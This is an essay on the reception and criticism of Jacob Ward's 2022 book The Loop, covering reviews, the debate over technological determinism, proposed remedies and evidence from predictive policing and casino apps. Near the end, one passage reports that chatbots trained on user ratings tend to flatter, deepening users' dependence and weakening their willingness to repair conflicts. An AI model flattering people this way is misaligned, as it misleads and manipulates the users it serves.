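# Reception and criticism of Jacob Ward's The Loop

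## What The Loop argues and how it was received

*The Loop*, subtitled *How Technology Is Creating a World Without Choices and How to Fight Back*, is a book by the American journalist Jacob Ward about artificial intelligence (AI) and how people make decisions. Hachette published the 304-page book in the United States on 25 January 2022 (Hachette Book Group, *The Loop*, 2022). The British edition came out on 10 March (Hachette UK, *The Loop*, 2022), and a paperback followed in 2023. The book first appeared ten months before ChatGPT, so the AI it covers is mostly software that recommends songs, places advertisements, scores borrowers and defendants, or directs police patrols. Ward claims that commercial use of such software will leave people with fewer choices and less ability to choose.

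When the book appeared, Ward was technology correspondent for NBC News and a former editor-in-chief of the magazine *Popular Science*. He had joined NBC in 2018 after five years at Al Jazeera, according to Omidyar Network's short biography, *Jacob Ward*. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 817 transcript* (2025), from a podcast on which he was a guest, Ward traces the book to two jobs he was doing at once. One was *Hacking Your Mind*, a public-television series about how much of human decision-making is unconscious. The other was his daily reporting, in which he kept meeting companies that hoped to steer people's behaviour with AI. He feared that these companies would amplify the most tribal and biased habits that the scientists in the series had described. He began writing during a fellowship at Stanford University in 2018–19, and gave an early version of the argument in *The Loop*, a talk at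 the Long Now Foundation (Ward, 2019). The subtitle then was "Decision Technology and How to Resist It", and Hachette planned to publish the book in 2020.

### From habit to product

Ward starts from dual-process theory, the view that thinking is partly fast and automatic (System 1) and partly slow and deliberate (System 2). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *The Loop*, a five-point summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Ward explains it with the example of a snake that slithers into a room, where everybody jumps without stopping to discuss the species. The fast system produces that reaction, and it also makes many decisions that feel like reasoning, such as whom to trust. Ward writes that people rely on it most of the time while believing that they are using the slow one. When people are under pressure or short of information, the fast system's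 choices are regular enough for a formula to predict.

These unconscious habits are the first of what Ward calls the three loops. The second consists of the businesses and institutions that exploit them. They do so, he argues, because "nobody makes money selling to your slow-thinking, creative, cautious, rational brain". In Marketplace's interview *When algorithms make the choices for us* (2022), he gives the example of companies that use precise targeting to find the people most susceptible to online casino simulations. Knowing about one's own biases offers little protection. The *Book Review of The Loop* by AI and Faith, an interfaith group concerned with the ethics of AI, reports that Ward sees staying away from the temptation as the only solution.

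In the third loop, AI systems automate the exploitation and feed it back. Ward argues that the technology is simpler than it looks. A system given a room full of dogs and cows to sort will settle on whatever variables separate them most easily, perhaps size, without learning anything else about either animal. Onlookers then mistake it for an expert on dogs and cows. Companies and governments use the same kind of pattern-matching to help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. Software that recommends, ranks or scores options in this way is called a decision-guidance system. According to AI and Faith, buyers are drawn to it by convenience, lower costs, efficiency and legal immunity.

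A decision-guidance system learns from past behaviour, so the options it offers resemble past choices. People pick from those options, and their picks become the data it learns from next. Ward calls this performativity, meaning roughly that a prediction helps bring about what it predicts. Over enough rounds, he expects people to consider and choose from fewer and fewer options.

This could happen on a music service. Ward uses Spotify as an example, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose a listener plays 30 songs in a week: 12 folk, 9 jazz, 6 hip-hop and 3 samba. The company wants the listener to keep playing, so its software favours the most-played genres by filling the next 30 places in proportion to the *square* of each genre's plays. The squares are 144, 81, 36 and 9, so the next playlist has 16 folk songs, 9 jazz, 4 hip-hop and 1 samba. The listener is cooking dinner and lets the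 playlist run. The software then adds those plays to the record and repeats the calculation, rounding to whole songs.

| Week | Folk | Jazz | Hip-hop | Samba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the listener's own choices) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

By the fourth week nine songs in ten are folk, although the listener still likes samba and nobody at the company decided to drop it. This result depends on two assumptions, one about the software and one about the listener. If the software merely copied the old proportions, the mix would stay at 12, 9, 6 and 3. If the listener went looking for samba in week 2, the record would include that too. Ward's forecast needs something like both assumptions to hold in real life: commercial systems must favour the safest choice, and people must mostly accept what they are offered.

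Ward thinks people lose the skill of choosing when software chooses for them. He told Marketplace that he used to make mixes for friends and could talk at length about any band in them. Now, when asked what he listens to, he says he has "no idea". Publicity for a Stanford event compared this to the effect of Google Maps on people's ability to find their way. The book's last chapters discuss remedies, including regulation, lawsuits and deliberately preserving some inefficiency.

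Mayday Bookstore's *Artificial Intelligence Didn't Write This* (2024), a pseudonymous review on the left-wing bookshop's blog, interprets the three loops differently. It maps them onto dual-process theory, with instinct as the first, slow deliberation as the second and machine imitation of both as the third. AI and Faith's version, which makes exploitation the second loop, fits Ward's own summary better because the commercial motive connects the psychology to the machines.

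### The reviews

Three large American newspapers reviewed *The Loop*. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on harmful algorithms, reviewed it for the *New York Times*, and Gabriel Nicholas, a technology-policy researcher, reviewed it for the *Washington Post*. The third review ran in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and the publisher credits it to the newspaper without naming the critic. Unless another page is named, quotations from these reviews come from excerpts on Book Marks, a website that collects and grades reviews. The excerpts contain many ellipses, so they may not convey the tone of the full reviews.

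O'Neil liked the psychology and called the book "a fascinating survey of the known spectrum of human biases." She also credited Ward with rebutting an assumption she associated with Silicon Valley, that AI will always do good, though she thought some of his examples did not work. Her praise for the survey carries some weight, but it applies to a summary of known research and does not settle whether AI turns those biases into a loop.

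The *Chronicle*'s reviewer was more favorable, calling the book "a strong entry in the canon" of technology criticism and admiring how Ward looks past the appeal of AI to machine-learning systems that even their designers cannot explain. The loop reminded the reviewer of soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The excerpt ends by responding to Ward's advice to value difficulty over ease with "There's an idea", a comment that could be approving or skeptical.

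Nicholas was hostile to the book, which he found one-sided and short of new ideas, and Book Marks files his review under "Pan". But he conceded that it had "the right anecdotes". The opening of his review, which appears on NetGalley's page for *The Loop*, where advance readers post their opinions, retells two of them: the gamblers who spend tens of thousands of real dollars on play money, and Ward's ride with police officers whose beat came from PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. In a short reader's post of April 2022, Nicholas also called Ward "a fine storyteller". This praise is decent evidence for the quality of the reporting because it comes from the book's harshest newspaper critic.

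Others admired how the book combines behavioral science with AI. Hachette quotes Alexis Madrigal, a host of *Forum* on the San Francisco public radio station KQED, who praised its "remarkable synthesis of a mountain of behavioral science research", combined with a travelogue through the history and practice of AI. KQED's page for the programme, *Jacob Ward on 'How Technology is Creating a World Without Choices'*, has only a neutral outline of the argument, so Madrigal probably said this on air, with Ward as his guest. The technology broadcaster Leo Laporte told Ward much the same on the TWiT podcast in 2025, and added that he could not put the book down. Hosts are usually kind to guests, but both men praised the same thing, and the combination is useful to readers who know only one of the two subjects.

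The computer scientist Cal Newport (2022) admired the feedback idea and included the book in a list of five he read in February. He describes Ward's warning as one about AI forming "a tight cybernetic feedback loop" with the biases of the human brain, and likens it to *The Terminator* with Kahneman in a starring role. He says the idea appealed to him because his own work deals with the unintended effects of technology on people and culture. His comment is only a paragraph long, so it shows that a specialist found the idea interesting but gives little indication of whether he had tested it.

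The reviewer for AI and Faith praised *The Loop* as a "measured, purposeful exploration of the gradual effects" of decision-guidance systems. This is a fair account of what sets the book apart, since much writing on AI's dangers looks ahead to a machine takeover. A slow loss of skill or variety is easy to miss because there is no single event to report. However, most of the review summarizes Ward's argument, and it does not object to any step.

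Less authoritative reviewers disagreed about which half of the book was better. Mayday Bookstore's reviewer preferred the reporting to the theory, valuing the breadth of present AI uses it covers and calling the loops "a clunky visualization". A deep-learning engineer who read an advance copy also rated the examples and interviews highest. Another advance reader on NetGalley thought Ward explains human decision-making better than the harm AI is already doing. In AudioFile's short notice, *The Loop* (2022), T.W. enjoyed the "fascinating science and cultural context" but gave much of the space to Ward's voice as narrator. Across all the reviews, most of the praise is for the psychology or the reporting. Fewer reviewers commend the link between them, and those who do, including Newport and the reviewer for AI and Faith, accept the narrowing of choice without questioning it.

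### Endorsements and borrowed words

The strongest praise for *The Loop* comes from endorsements. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who later wrote the critical book *Zucked*, called it "the best book I have ever read about AI", a line Hachette used in the first sentence of its description. John Markoff, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist who has written a history of AI and robotics, called it a "powerful account" and a wake-up call. Cecilia Kang, co-author of a book on Facebook, and the science writer Adam Rogers also endorsed it. These endorsers are well informed, and their praise is some evidence of the book's merit. But publishers select endorsements to sell books and leave out reservations, so these don't show the range of opinion.

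Hachette's page lists endorsements and newspaper reviews together, along with praise from Ali Velshi of MSNBC and Hoda Kotb of the *Today* show. Velshi and Kotb were colleagues of Ward, who reported for both outlets.

Hachette's quotation from O'Neil's mixed review uses her words but stops before her reservation about the examples. It joins her phrase about the "fascinating survey" to her remark about Silicon Valley with an ellipsis. An older page on Ward's own website has O'Neil calling the book "a fascinating and unsettling survey", but the words "and unsettling" are in neither the Book Marks excerpt nor Hachette's version. Somebody seems to have combined her phrase with Kang's endorsement, which opens with "Fascinating and unsettling". The same page says that "reviewers" are calling the book "a brilliant look at how A.I. turned to the dark side", which is a reworded line from McNamee's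 endorsement. A newer page on the site quotes O'Neil without the extra words.

The *Chronicle* quotation also seems to have been cut. In Hachette's version, the reviewer welcomes "a shelf of excellent critiques" of technology and then continues, "But The Loop is a strong entry in the canon". The "But" doesn't contrast with anything, so a less flattering sentence about the genre may once have stood between the two. Publishers routinely trim reviews, and none of this is serious misconduct, but it does make the quotations on the publisher's and author's pages a poor guide to what the critics thought overall.

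### Readers and scholars

Ordinary readers mostly liked the book. On Goodreads, where members rate books, *The Loop* (2022) had 499 ratings in February 2026: 122 of five stars, 197 of four, 132 of three, 38 of two and 10 of one. They average about 3.8 stars, and nearly two-thirds are four or five stars.

With that many ratings, chance alone would shift the mean by less than a tenth of a star, but the raters are self-selected. People who pick up a book with this subtitle are likely to be worried about technology already, and only some of them leave a score. Some had free advance copies from the publisher. Several reviews appear on both Goodreads and NetGalley, so the two sites are not independent samples. It is also hard to know what raters are scoring. The deep-learning engineer thought that shaky technical explanations damaged the book's credibility, but gave it three stars because the examples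 were so interesting. The mean of 3.8 measures how much people who chose the book enjoyed it, which has little bearing on whether choice is narrowing.

People in technology and public policy took an interest early on. Commonwealth Club's *NBC's Jacob Ward* (2022) lists a talk Ward gave in California two days after publication, moderated by DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the United States. That April, David Priess (2022), a former CIA officer, interviewed Ward on *The Chatter Podcast* for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. On 19 April Ward discussed the book with Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, in a weekly seminar series. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Loop* (2022), which announced the seminar, Ward drew on interviews with more than 100 scientists. These invitations show that people in these fields thought the subject worth discussing,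 though Ward already had ties to Stanford, where he began the book. Searches of scholarly databases and the wider web found no journal review of *The Loop* and no academic work that engages with its argument in any depth.

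## Whether the book treats the loss of choice as inevitable

Several critics found *The Loop* too gloomy, and some of their complaints come close to a charge of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change along a set course, whatever people decide. A determinist would say that the car was bound to produce suburbs and motorways. An opponent would reply that governments chose to build motorways and neglect buses, and could have done otherwise.

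The word "determinism" appears in none of the blog reviews or readers' posts about *The Loop*, nor in the published excerpts from the newspaper reviews. Anyone who wants to make the charge has to assemble it from narrower complaints, which run together three claims:

- Technology sets society's course, so nobody can stop the narrowing of choice.
- People cannot resist their unconscious habits.
- The profit motive always bends AI to harm.

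A writer could hold any of these views without the others. For example, someone could consistently believe both that most smokers can't quit by willpower and that governments can reduce the number of people who start by taxing cigarettes.

### Whether technology sets the course

Ward sounds most like a determinist when he predicts that within the next "generation or two" people will be "an entirely different species", one that is distracted, obedient and helpless to resist the technologies that choose for it. Nicholas quotes the passage in the part of his review on NetGalley. Ward presumably means a change in habits and skills. He can't mean a biological change, because in a 2026 interview on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show he puts the age of the modern human form at about 200,000 years.

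The deep-learning engineer on NetGalley quotes a sentence of Ward's that is harder to excuse: anything AI can do in one part of life "will inevitably metastasize into others". The engineer called this fear-mongering and said that transferring a model's learning between tasks is hard enough within the same field.

Nicholas also reports a more modest idea, that AI is hard to remove once people or institutions have adopted it. In Ward's example, a police department that trusts the PredPol software may stop budgeting for detectives' overtime. A few years later it has fewer detective hours to fall back on, so cancelling the subscription would leave a gap. Reversing the decision would be expensive but far from impossible.

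Elsewhere Ward presents the loss of choice as conditional. In AI and Faith's paraphrase, choices will narrow "without legal action and regulation", and Hachette's description of the book includes the words "if we don't act fast". Some of the certainty also comes from AI and Faith's reviewer, who writes that "we will experience" the "collapsing spiral of choice" that Ward introduces with "I worry that".

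Readers on Goodreads quote two passages from the book that contradict determinism. In one, Ward denies that humanity is on "a preordained flight path toward a better life" and calls the present "an improvisation". He is arguing against guaranteed progress, which would still leave room for guaranteed decline, but an improvisation has no set course in either direction. In the other, he writes that "we are capable, as a society, of making choices and rules". Danaylov (2025), in *Jacob Ward on The Loop, AI, and a World Without Real Choices*, the notes to a podcast interview, adds that Ward worries more about the faith that AI will fix everything than about the technology. This also suggests that the loss of choice is avoidable, since people can give up that faith.

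A forecast can be bleak even if it depends on whether regulation happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of the loop closing at 90% without regulation and 20% with it, and the chance of regulation at 10%. The overall chance of the loop closing is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. This forecaster expects the loop to close but also believes that regulation would make that much less likely. Ward seems to hold a similar view, since the engineer quotes him doubting that people in power would act even on a clear problem with a clear solution.

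Apart from that one "inevitably", Ward rejects the claim that technology sets society's course, but he does believe there is a deadline for changing it. AI and Faith's reviewer describes the closing of the loop as "a point of no return". This fits Ward's theory, because people who had lost the skill of choosing would need that skill to reverse the change. None of the reviewers explains how anyone would know that the point had passed.

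### Whether people can resist their habits

Some readers objected that people can always act otherwise. One customer review on the shopping site Desertcart rejected the idea that AI turns everyone into "button clicking idiots". The reviewer argued that AI only predicts the future from the past, and that "we have the agency to do something different". The reviewer expected educated people to see what the software does to their behaviour and break the cycle themselves, with the kind of light regulation that the reviewer thought had suited cars and airplanes. But cars and airplanes became as safe as they are under extensive regulation, and airplane safety doesn't depend on how well educated the passengers are.

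Mayday Bookstore's reviewer, writing in June 2024, thought Ward made nearly everyone look easily fooled, whether through instinct, laziness or gullibility, as if "we just got out of a cave". The reviewer agrees that people guess, use stereotypes and misjudge risk, calling this "all true", but objects to the book's overall picture of humanity. Nicholas had much the same reaction in his Goodreads post, which puts the book in the "Wake Up, Sheeple!" strain of writing against technology. But his mocking summary also has Ward crying that "we need to do something!", which Ward would have no reason to say if he thought the loss of choice was inevitable.

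Several of Ward's own statements support these critics. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he writes that decision-guidance systems will shape behaviour in ways "that we will irresistibly follow". His website mentions an "irresistible tendency" to take mental shortcuts. In the Harbinger interview, he said that "we're not making our own choices" the vast majority of the time.

Ward's examples are less bleak than his adjectives. In the same interview, he described the Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, who opens her talks by congratulating the audience that nobody there will die that day for being different. Ward credits this to a conscious decision to resist tribal instinct. He also described backcountry rescuers whose shovels carry a reminder to judge avalanche risk by the math and ignore their emotions, because people excited about a slope tend to underrate its danger.

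In both cases people resist with help. Ward made this point in Modern CTO's *How AI Will Dissolve Our Brains Just Like Google Maps*, a podcast interview from around early 2026. The host, Joel Beasley, suggested that anyone aware of the danger could use discipline to keep chosen skills sharp. Ward agreed that some people would manage it and expected them to be the winners. He was more concerned about everyone else, and compared them to the millions who could not resist cigarettes by being stoical, which is why governments stepped in.

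An institution can help by making people slow down. A federal judge told Ward that defendants could enter a plea by swiping on a phone. Courts make them appear in person instead, and the inconvenience forces them to think.

Ward's case supports the claim that most people don't resist their habits unaided, which is weaker than the claim his critics attack. This weaker claim is enough to make his warning conditional, because people can get help. Legislators drafting a gambling law, for example, can calmly set up protections for people who will later be tempted to gamble. But legislators and judges have the same brains as everybody else, and Ward calls the slow, rational system "super glitchy". His argument therefore needs groups to reason somewhat better than their members do under pressure, which would be impossible if humans were literally "helpless to resist". Groups plausibly can reason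 better, and the history of smoking is some evidence that they do.

It also matters who would protect people. In The Creative Process' *How AI is Reshaping Reality, Creativity & Our Future*, Ward hopes that American courts will move "away from the idea that everybody is in charge of themselves". He envies China's limits on children's social media but does not want its top-down control, or a "random four-year executive" making the rules. He wants something between China's system and no rules, a range so wide that it leaves most of the question unresolved.

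### Whether profit always turns AI to harm

Nicholas mainly criticizes the book for being one-sided. In the excerpt on Book Marks, he writes that it "tries to prove that AI is, almost without exception, bad", but that Ward's own examples usually don't fit that claim.

One of those examples is an app called coParenter. In *What's it like when an algorithm moderates your divorce*, an excerpt from the book, Ward (2022) visits Yacqueline, a Californian mother who could not settle even the smallest arrangement with her son's father without a fight. A judge ordered them to communicate only through the app. Its software compares their messages with past negotiations, including some 20,000 agreements about matters such as swapping days and holidays, and proposes terms when it recognizes the pattern. When the parents discussed karate lessons, it interrupted to suggest an informal agreement that other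 couples had used thousands of times, and they adapted it. It also warns them about abusive language. The company claims that more than 80% of couples who start using the app never return to a family court judge.

Ward concludes, "I don't know whether this is good or bad". He wonders whether the app is training the parents or acting as "training wheels that never come off". Yacqueline's account supports both readings because she swears less than she used to but can't imagine communicating with her ex outside the app.

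Ward leaves open whether the app's influence is good. A writer determined to prove AI bad would hardly have done that, so the passage counts against Nicholas. But it doesn't clear Ward completely, because he adds that he knows the app's effect is "incredibly powerful" and likely to last across generations. That is surprisingly certain, given that Yacqueline's son was five at the time.

AI that helps parents resolve disputes also appears as both a hopeful example and a critical one. AI and Faith's reviewer lists apps that teach parents to communicate among the book's hopeful cases. In the Next Big Idea Club summary, Ward mentions custody mediation as something companies build with AI while more useful work goes undone. As an example of that work, he describes a researcher who, given the country's birth certificates, could identify the apartments that need repainting to protect children from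 lead. Ward says nobody pays to remove lead paint because "nobody's making money" from it.

Another hopeful case is insurance for homes in fire zones. Mayday Bookstore's reviewer describes a system that uses 30 facts about a house instead of the few broad ones insurers had relied on. An owner who would be rejected under a cruder score can learn which improvements would help, perhaps clearing brush or replacing a roof. This works against the loop because the advice depends on what the owner could do next, whereas an ordinary risk score reflects only the past.

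Ward doesn't say that profit always ruins AI, and he couldn't do so consistently, since coParenter and insurance are both businesses. His formula is "Good AI is perfectly possible, but money tends to ruin it", and "tends" is about right for his evidence. He told Harbinger that when a man building chatbots to help people with addictions approached investors, about half suggested using his knowledge to make products more addictive. The story is secondhand, but it shows how money can redirect a technology without that outcome being inevitable.

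Mayday Bookstore's reviewer criticizes Ward from the other side, for seeing the profiteering but ignoring the profit motive when he proposes solutions. The reviewer compares his theory to Marx's model of base and superstructure, in which the economy (the base) shapes law, politics and culture, and argues that Ward puts psychology where the economy should be and so neglects the material basis of society. Ward is much milder than Jathan Sadowski, whose *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (reviewed in Forelle, 2026) traces technology's harms to the capitalist principles at the heart of the systems. It is unfair to say that Ward leaves out the economy, since businesses make up his second loop, but he does begin with the brain, which makes human weakness look like the root of the trouble.

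### The remedies

Ward's remedies rely heavily on courts. AI and Faith's reviewer reports "impressive legal wins" against makers of online casino games that deliberately encourage addiction among their heaviest spenders. Mayday Bookstore's reviewer says Ward wants courts to treat making money from engagement as a form of theft. Ward told Marketplace that companies that play on unconscious impulses should have to disclose some of their marketing and prediction methods, as a step towards regulation.

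Later events have given the legal route some support. In the 2026 Harbinger interview, Ward cited two cases over harm to children, one that Meta lost in New Mexico and one that Meta and YouTube lost in Los Angeles. He sees them as the start of a legal category of "behavioral harm", alongside physical and financial injury. The cases are narrower than his theory, but they make it harder to dismiss lawsuits as wishful thinking.

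For technologies that society needs, Ward proposes a system that is easier on companies. His model is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which the United States created in the 1980s when lawsuits threatened to drive vaccine makers out of the business. People who believe a vaccine has injured them file a claim with a federal court and don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, and manufacturers are protected from most lawsuits.

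According to AI and Faith, Ward would extend the idea to self-driving cars but not to firearms. In a direct copy, again with invented numbers, companies might pay $200 for each of 100,000 cars, raising $20 million. A pedestrian hit by one of the cars would apply to the fund with medical records instead of spending years trying to prove a fault in software that even its designers may not understand. If awards averaged $500,000, the fund could pay 40 of them. The pedestrian would get money sooner, and the companies could predict their costs. But careful and careless makers would pay the same fee, so the careless ones would face less pressure than they would from lawsuits.

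Critics thought Ward's proposals lacked substance. Mayday Bookstore's reviewer called them "sub-reformist", said that even the EU had better ideas, and warned that wealthy interests regularly weaken regulation after activists win it. The engineer found no "concrete action items". A Goodreads reader noted how much the proposals depend on other people, writing that if courts won't rule against addictive products and politicians won't legislate, "I guess we're just screwed?" When Beasley told Ward that his lack of answers was frustrating, Ward replied, "I get that criticism a lot". He then suggested that chatbots should flatter people less and stop talking about themselves in the first person, and that companies should pay apprentices. Beasley pointed out that neither was legislation.

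The engineer's complaint goes too far, since even Mayday Bookstore's hostile reviewer lists seven proposals. A better objection is that several of them don't address the narrowing of choice. Compensation, for example, requires an identifiable injury, and a listener who has gradually stopped exploring music can't show one the way a car crash victim can with a date and a hospital bill.

Critics pay little attention to the remedy that fits best. A Goodreads reader quotes Ward's suggestion to "jam a fist into the pudding and scramble it a little bit" and takes it as a call for some randomness in the algorithms. On a music service, this could mean reserving three of every 30 places on a playlist for genres the listener has rarely played. Samba would then stay on the playlist, and the listener would keep getting chances to choose it. A company that earns more from the safest song has little reason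 to do this unless listeners ask for it or a regulator requires it.

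## Whether the evidence supports the argument

Ward's argument has three premises: people are biased in predictable ways, AI systems find and exploit those biases, and repeated use of the systems narrows choice. Each needs its own evidence, because proving that people misjudge risk, for example, would not show that Spotify has narrowed anyone's taste in music.

Most objections concern the second and third premises. The advance reader who blogs at Steve's Book Stuff preferred Ward's psychology to his account of present harm. He noted that the book doesn't discuss how social media algorithms reinforce tribal responses to politics. He only suspected that AI was partly to blame for these responses, but the omission is odd because a fear of amplified tribalism led Ward to write the book.

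### Predictable biases

The first premise has the most support. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time, with 57% in the first quarter of the trials and 52% in the rest. The bias was real but small, and it faded with practice. A three-point bias across a group is also a poor guide to what any one person will answer.

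Some of the psychology behind the book is more contested. Ward draws on the work of Mahzarin Banaji, who helped develop the Implicit Association Test. In the race version, people sort faces and words using two keys. Someone who sorts faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do gets a score indicating a preference for white people. Researchers dispute how well that score predicts behaviour. Anthony Greenwald, Banaji and two colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.24 between race scores and behaviour in a 2009 review of earlier studies. Frederick Oswald and colleagues put it at about 0.15 in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in behaviour associated with the score, about 6% and 2% respectively.

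Greenwald, Banaji and Brian Nosek replied in 2015 that small effects can matter a great deal when they affect many people or recur often. That reply supports Ward's argument about companies, because a business with millions of customers can profit from a slight tendency in their behavior, but not his stronger claim that individuals "irresistibly follow" their instincts.

### Casino games and predictive policing

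In her review, excerpted on Book Marks, O'Neil concludes that "not all of [Ward's] examples work". She agrees that police use of facial recognition and pretrial risk scores should make people wary of AI. But she thinks Ward faces "an uphill battle" because of actor-observer bias, which she says leads most people to assume that such systems won't target them soon. (Psychologists usually use the term for the habit of explaining one's own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character.)

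This complaint is mainly about persuasion. A reader who never expects to be arrested may feel nothing about a bail score that seriously harms defendants. How strongly an example affects readers doesn't determine how good it is as evidence. Two of Ward's most memorable cases, casino-style games and the policing software PredPol, support different parts of his argument.

The games are slots, blackjack and poker apps that are free to start. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* explains that when the free tokens run out, players can buy more with real money but can never win any money back. Keith Whyte of the National Council on Problem Gambling told the television station KING 5 that people worldwide lost over $5 billion on such games in 2019, about $3.5 billion of it in the United States. *Social Casinos*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that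 one woman in Dallas said she had lost $400,000. It also describes a site that gives vulnerable customers VIP status to keep them playing.

The gambling example is good evidence that companies find people with a weakness and profit from it. It is weaker evidence about AI, since casinos were courting heavy losers long before machine learning, and a VIP scheme doesn't require it. The Boston College article puts gambling addicts at only 1% of Americans. That is more than three million people, but their experience can't show what recommendation software does to everyone else.

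PredPol works quite differently. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and advises officers to spend their free time in those with the highest predicted risk. Its only inputs are the type, time and place of past crimes. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, gives the published formula:

risk = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate, θ sets how much each past crime adds to the risk, and ω sets how fast that increase fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.010, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018, which nearly triples the risk to 0.028. A burglary 30 days ago adds only 0.001. The software ranks the boxes, and in the city Jabri studied, officers received the top 24 in each district every shift.

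A loop can start if officers in a box record offences they would have missed elsewhere. Those offences raise the box's score, which brings the officers back. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol's founders acknowledged this danger in a 2018 paper. The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 police agencies and found that the software targeted Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods most. In Elgin, Illinois, it made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for one low-income housing complex, compared with 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.

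In 11 cities that supplied arrest records, the places with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates in general. A loop would produce this pattern, but so would software that pointed officers to places they already went. The reporters couldn't tell whether officers had followed the predictions.

One department, in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough patrol data for closer analysis. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The low match rate is partly due to the number of predictions. The software issued about 80 a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most would have failed however well it chose locations. A fairer test would compare the software's locations with locations chosen at random.

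Plainfield's later experience fits Ward's argument less well. He expects people to defer to such systems and then find them hard to remove, but Plainfield officials said they never used the software to direct patrols, and Captain David Guarino said the department got rid of it because it hardly used it. The subscription had cost $20,500 in the first year and $15,500 in the second. Elgin's officers also questioned the predictions. Both cities are fairly small, though, and a large force under pressure to save money might behave differently.

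Jabri's study offers better evidence because it compares boxes that officers received with similar ones that they did not. In November 2019 an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people added two kinds of burglary to its predictions, so officers began to receive a new set of boxes. The software kept calculating the old set without sending it out. Jabri therefore compared the old boxes from before the change, when officers received them, with those calculated afterwards. Police presence cut serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, and Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved nearby. The effects on arrests were racially unequal. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, and Jabri found weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose.

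These results show that a feedback loop can run in either direction. If patrols prevent robberies, fewer are recorded in a box and its score falls. If patrols uncover offences that officers have discretion over, such as drug possession, the score rises. PredPol's chief executive said the company advised against predicting drug crimes for this sort of reason, but The Markup found four places doing it anyway. A rival company, HunchLab, tried to weaken the loop by evening out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received.

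Each case contains only part of Ward's loop. The casino games exploit a psychological weakness but reveal little about how feedback changes choices over time. PredPol can create feedback, but it works from crime reports and doesn't exploit unconscious habits.

Flattering chatbots, which became common after the book came out, fit its argument more closely. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and developers use those ratings to train the next model. The article *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattery was common across leading models. Flattery made people trust and depend on the AI more, and left them less willing to repair conflicts with others.

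### The engineer's objections

The most detailed technical criticism comes from the deep-learning engineer, who reviewed the book on NetGalley as Jocelyn in October 2021. She found the most problems in chapter 7, where Ward introduces the vocabulary of machine learning. She was reading an advance copy, so Hachette may have corrected some of the errors before publication.

She thinks Ward is confused about objective functions. An objective function is the measure that a system is trained to maximize or minimize. Suppose a video service can recommend either a five-minute sketch that people usually finish or an hour-long lecture that they usually leave after 12 minutes. A service trained to maximize minutes watched would recommend the lecture (12 minutes against 5), while one trained to maximize the share of the video watched would recommend the sketch (100% against 20%). Ward writes that one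 person's objective function may differ greatly from another's, as though people had them too.

Ward seems to mean goals, and the slip does little harm to his argument, which depends on the idea that the measure a company uses can differ from what its customers or society would want. Jocelyn lists a version of that idea among the book's worthwhile points.

She also objects that Ward's example of reinforcement learning is really supervised learning. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with the right answers attached, such as 1,000 emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards. An app might send notifications at different hours, receive a point whenever the user opens one, and settle on 11 p.m., when the user is tired and bored.

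This mistake matters more because the two methods support different parts of the book. The spam filter repeats judgments that people have already made, which is how Ward thinks past choices limit future ones. The notification app can find a weakness that nobody had noticed, which is how he thinks AI exploits people. Readers need to distinguish the two methods to judge which danger a particular product poses.

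Jocelyn also argues that in chapter 9 Ward mistakes engagement for emotion. A story site such as Wattpad can count comments, but 5,000 comments on a chapter could mean that readers wept, laughed or argued about the ending. She says such companies want to know whether a story excites their community and aren't trying to produce one simple feeling in everybody. She suggests that if popular art is becoming trite, the reason may be that work for a mass audience has to be inoffensive, and she gives Marvel as an example. This is a fair objection to Ward's claim that algorithms match art to a few basic emotions. It weakens his claim about exploitation less, because a company can profit from a reaction without knowing what the reaction is.

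She is plainly right on one point of fact. Ward writes that AI "is being refined entirely inside for-profit companies", but his next example is a Georgia Tech project that received money from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Two of her other objections look weaker now. One concerns transfer learning, in which engineers reuse what a model has learned on one task for another, such as retraining a model that recognizes animals to spot tumours. Jocelyn found this hard even between closely related tasks, so she dismissed Ward's warning that algorithms built for one job could do many others. Today a single general-purpose model can translate a contract, write software and summarize medical notes without separate training for each. Ward was closer to right about the technology's direction, but his conclusion that AI will "inevitably" spread from one part of life to others still doesn't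 follow, because a court can decline to use a model even if it is able to assess bail applications.

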